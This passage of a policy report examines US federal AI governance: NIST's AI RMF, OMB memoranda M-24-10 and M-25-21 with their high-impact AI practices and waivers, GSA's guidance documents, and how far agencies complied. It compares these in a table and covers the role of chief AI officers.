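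The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Fairness is therefore a goal in its own right in the framework, whereas in the order it is at most implied by respect for civil rights. Like GSA's toolkit, the framework leaves each organization to decide how much risk is acceptable.

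NIST added a companion document on generative AI to the framework in July 2024. A year later, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. No revised edition appears to have been published. NIST was still expanding the framework in April 2026, when it published a concept note for an addition on critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulatory Update for Energy*.

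### What OMB made compulsory

OMB issued the first detailed rules in M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They set minimum practices for two kinds of AI. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect things such as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. "Rights-impacting" AI served as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affected people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services.

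For both kinds, agencies had to assess the likely impact, test the system in realistic conditions, have it independently evaluated, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give public notice in plain language. If the benefits still did not outweigh the risks after the agency tried to reduce those risks, it was not supposed to use the system, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*.

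Agencies using rights-impacting AI had further duties on equity, fairness and algorithmic discrimination, as the National Law Review noted. They also had to consult affected communities, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, offer human review and, where practicable, let people opt out. By December 1, 2024, an agency had to comply, obtain an extension or waiver, or stop using the system, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

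These rules were in force for only about a year. On April 3, 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought, replaced them with M-25-21. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on:

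- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including classified information.

Fifteen categories of use, such as deciding on benefits or screening job applicants, are presumed to be high-impact. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

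High-impact AI has seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before launch.
2. Complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and the person accepting the risk signs.
3. Monitor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate the system.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Offer people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
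7. Take feedback from users and the public, "where appropriate".

If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

The practices have two exceptions. A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Limited pilot projects are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them, people can opt in and out when possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable.

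M-25-21 does not separately require agencies to assess equity, tell people that AI contributed to a decision, or, except in pilots, let them opt out. There is a reasonable case for dropping the opt-out, since agencies might otherwise have to run a second, manual process indefinitely. The case for dropping the notice is much weaker, because people who don't know that AI was involved can still appeal a decision but are unlikely to challenge an error in the AI system.

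The deadlines ran from the date of the memorandum. Agencies had to name a chief AI officer by June 2, 2025 and publish a compliance plan by September 30. They had until April 3, 2026 to put the minimum practices in place.

No successor has turned up. GovContractFinder's *What does OMB's memoranda page actually confirm about federal AI guidance* lists OMB memoranda from 2026, but they are about oversight of federal technology and the move to new encryption. In September 2026, an inspector general was still using the high-impact category to judge an agency.

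### Testing the claimed connections

In its 2023 annual report, GSA wrote that the community "continuously adapts its programming" to the order and to the AI Training Act. The claim is plausible for training, which the ninth principle calls for and the community often provided, but there is little evidence for it beyond that. The report's reference list cites the section of the order that contains the principles, but GSA doesn't link any activity to a particular principle in the text. The community was also more than a year old when Trump signed the order.

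The toolkit cites neither the order nor the AI RMF. It could not have used the AI RMF, because NIST published the first draft in March 2022, two months after the date on the toolkit. But the order was already 13 months old. The Federal AI Community of Practice did refer to NIST's "recommended controls", which are not part of the AI RMF.

The guide is more closely related to the executive order and NIST's AI RMF, though still loosely. In the August 2023 copy, GSA recommended the order to readers who wanted to "dive more deeply" into responsible AI. It also linked to the first draft of the AI RMF, although the final version had been out for seven months. The chapter's list of "building blocks" comes from a different NIST page and leaves out accountability and transparency, which the AI RMF includes.

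GSA's advice could also have influenced OMB's rules. Congress told OMB to consider the input of GSA's administrator, along with the order's principles, when it wrote its guidance, according to a copy of the US Code on CustomsMobile. No record shows whether GSA passed on anything from the toolkit, the guide or the working group.

Vought gave GSA little to do in M-25-21. The memorandum's table of required actions has entries only for OMB and for agencies in general. Elsewhere it mentions the annual AI training that GSA provides with OMB, and a footnote encourages agencies to draw on GSA's AI Community of Practice when they share code and models. OMB thus pointed agencies to the community for help with sharing software, not for advice on fairness or risk. (GSA has more power as a buyer. In the fall of 2026, it issued an AI purchasing policy that could apply to new contracts at once, according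 to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.)

### The questions beside the rules

The table matches the main questions in the toolkit and the guide with the order's principles (numbered as above), the AI RMF's functions and OMB's current practices. A match means that the documents cover similar ground, but they may not cite one another. The matches are the author's own, and some questions could reasonably go with a different principle or function.

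| Question | Order's principle | AI RMF function | M-25-21 practice | Compulsory for high-impact AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the system for? (both) | 2 | Map | Impact assessment | Yes |
| Has the agency considered alternatives to AI? (guide) | 2 | Map | Impact assessment | Partly: it must compare the benefits with its existing process |
| Are the data representative? (toolkit) | 3 | Measure | Impact assessment | Partly: the data must suit the purpose |
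| How accurate must the results be? (toolkit) | 3 | Measure | Testing before launch | Partly: testing is required, but there is no set minimum |
| How will the team find biased results? (both) | 1 | Measure | Impact assessment, monitoring | Partly: for unlawful discrimination |
| Who notices and corrects failures? (guide) | 6, 9 | Govern | Human oversight | Yes |
| Do people know that an algorithm is involved? (both) | 8 | Govern | None | No |
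| Can people contest or appeal a result? (guide) | 9 | Manage | Human review and appeal | Yes, "when appropriate" |
| Can people opt out? (guide) | None | Manage | None outside pilots | No |
| Does anyone check the system after launch? (guide) | 7 | Manage | Monitoring | Yes |
| Can users send feedback? (toolkit) | None | Measure | Public feedback | Yes, "where appropriate" |

Binding rules now at least partly cover nine of the 11 questions. The other two concern notice and the option to opt out, which M-24-10 required for rights-impacting AI. An agency that closely followed GSA's voluntary guide would therefore do more on both than OMB now requires.

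The overlap is weak evidence of influence, since GAO's 2021 framework covers many of the same subjects and OMB's staff had plenty of other models. OMB also added requirements that GSA's documents lack, most importantly a signature from the person who accepts the risk and a duty to stop using the AI if the agency does not comply. But OMB set no limit on unequal error rates, so the hypothetical benefits agency could meet all seven practices without closing its gap in delays, unless the gap amounted to unlawful discrimination.

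### How far agencies complied

Agencies were slow to carry out even the order's basic task of listing their AI. In December 2023, GAO reported on 23 agencies, 20 of which had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses in total. Only five of the 20 inventories were comprehensive. The other 15 had missing or inaccurate data, which matters because an agency cannot test or monitor a system it doesn't know it has. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB.

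Agencies also had mixed results in meeting the April 3, 2026 deadline for the minimum practices. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and found that some had met the requirements, some were still finishing and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. It listed the departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs, NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and GSA itself among those that had complied. FedScoop relied on what agencies reported and did not audit them, so its survey doesn't show how well they tested their systems.

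Other agencies had reclassified some of their uses so that the practices no longer applied. Reclassifying a use may be a legitimate correction, but it is also the easiest way to avoid the work the practices require, and the rules make that possible. FedScoop found in 2025 that agencies' plans for M-25-21 already differed in how many steps they took to decide which uses were high-impact.

The most important judgment is whether an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for the decision. The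 advice makes sense if staff read every application. If they read only those that the AI ranks highest, the ranking determines who gets considered, even though a person makes the final choice. OMB also states that human oversight does not by itself take a use out of the category.

Some agencies lacked the basic structures for making such judgments. The Small Business Administration's inspector general found in September 2026 that the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). OMB's deadline for setting up a board had passed more than a year earlier.

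Staffing is another obstacle. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Human oversight is one of the seven practices, and a department cannot provide it without enough staff, although one official's remark does not show that the department broke any rule.

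### Chief AI officers and their council

In fiscal 2023, when the working group was active, agencies had no general requirement to appoint a chief AI officer. OMB introduced that requirement in March 2024 with M-24-10, and at least 57 agencies had filled the post by that July, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The Trump administration kept the post, along with the agencies' governance boards and the Chief AI Officer Council, which OMB chairs.

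Under M-25-21, these officers have powers that the community lacks. They decide how their agency identifies high-impact AI, oversee compliance and grant waivers. They can also override a colleague who has concluded that a use is not high-impact.

The council also took on work similar to the community's. Vought called it the "primary interagency body" for coordination and told it to develop and promote shared templates, technical resources and good examples of AI use. Its members include the chief AI officers of the largest agencies, and it is due to close in April 2030 unless OMB extends it. Vought also told the council to advance the principles in "Section 6" of Executive Order 13960, but that section covers interagency bodies, and the principles are in Section 3.

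While M-24-10 was in force, NIST was working with the council's own risk management group to adapt the AI RMF for agencies and find resources and tools they could use, Martin Stanley of NIST said at a conference covered in GovCIO Media & Research's *Responsible AI Development Requires Risk Management*. Kaeli Yuen of the Department of Veterans Affairs said agencies needed the help because M-24-10 was not "very specific on how we measure those things". Her department had received more than 600 responses to its call for AI uses, and she said the hard part was teaching the people responsible for them to evaluate the risks.

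M-25-21 does not mention NIST or the AI RMF, and it is unclear whether the joint work continued after April 2025. GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) assigns the review of AI projects to a governance board and an oversight committee. High-impact uses, such as Login.gov's face matching to verify people's identity, need an impact statement, an independent evaluation plan and real-world test results before launch. Under the plan, the community runs training, peer learning sessions and office hours.
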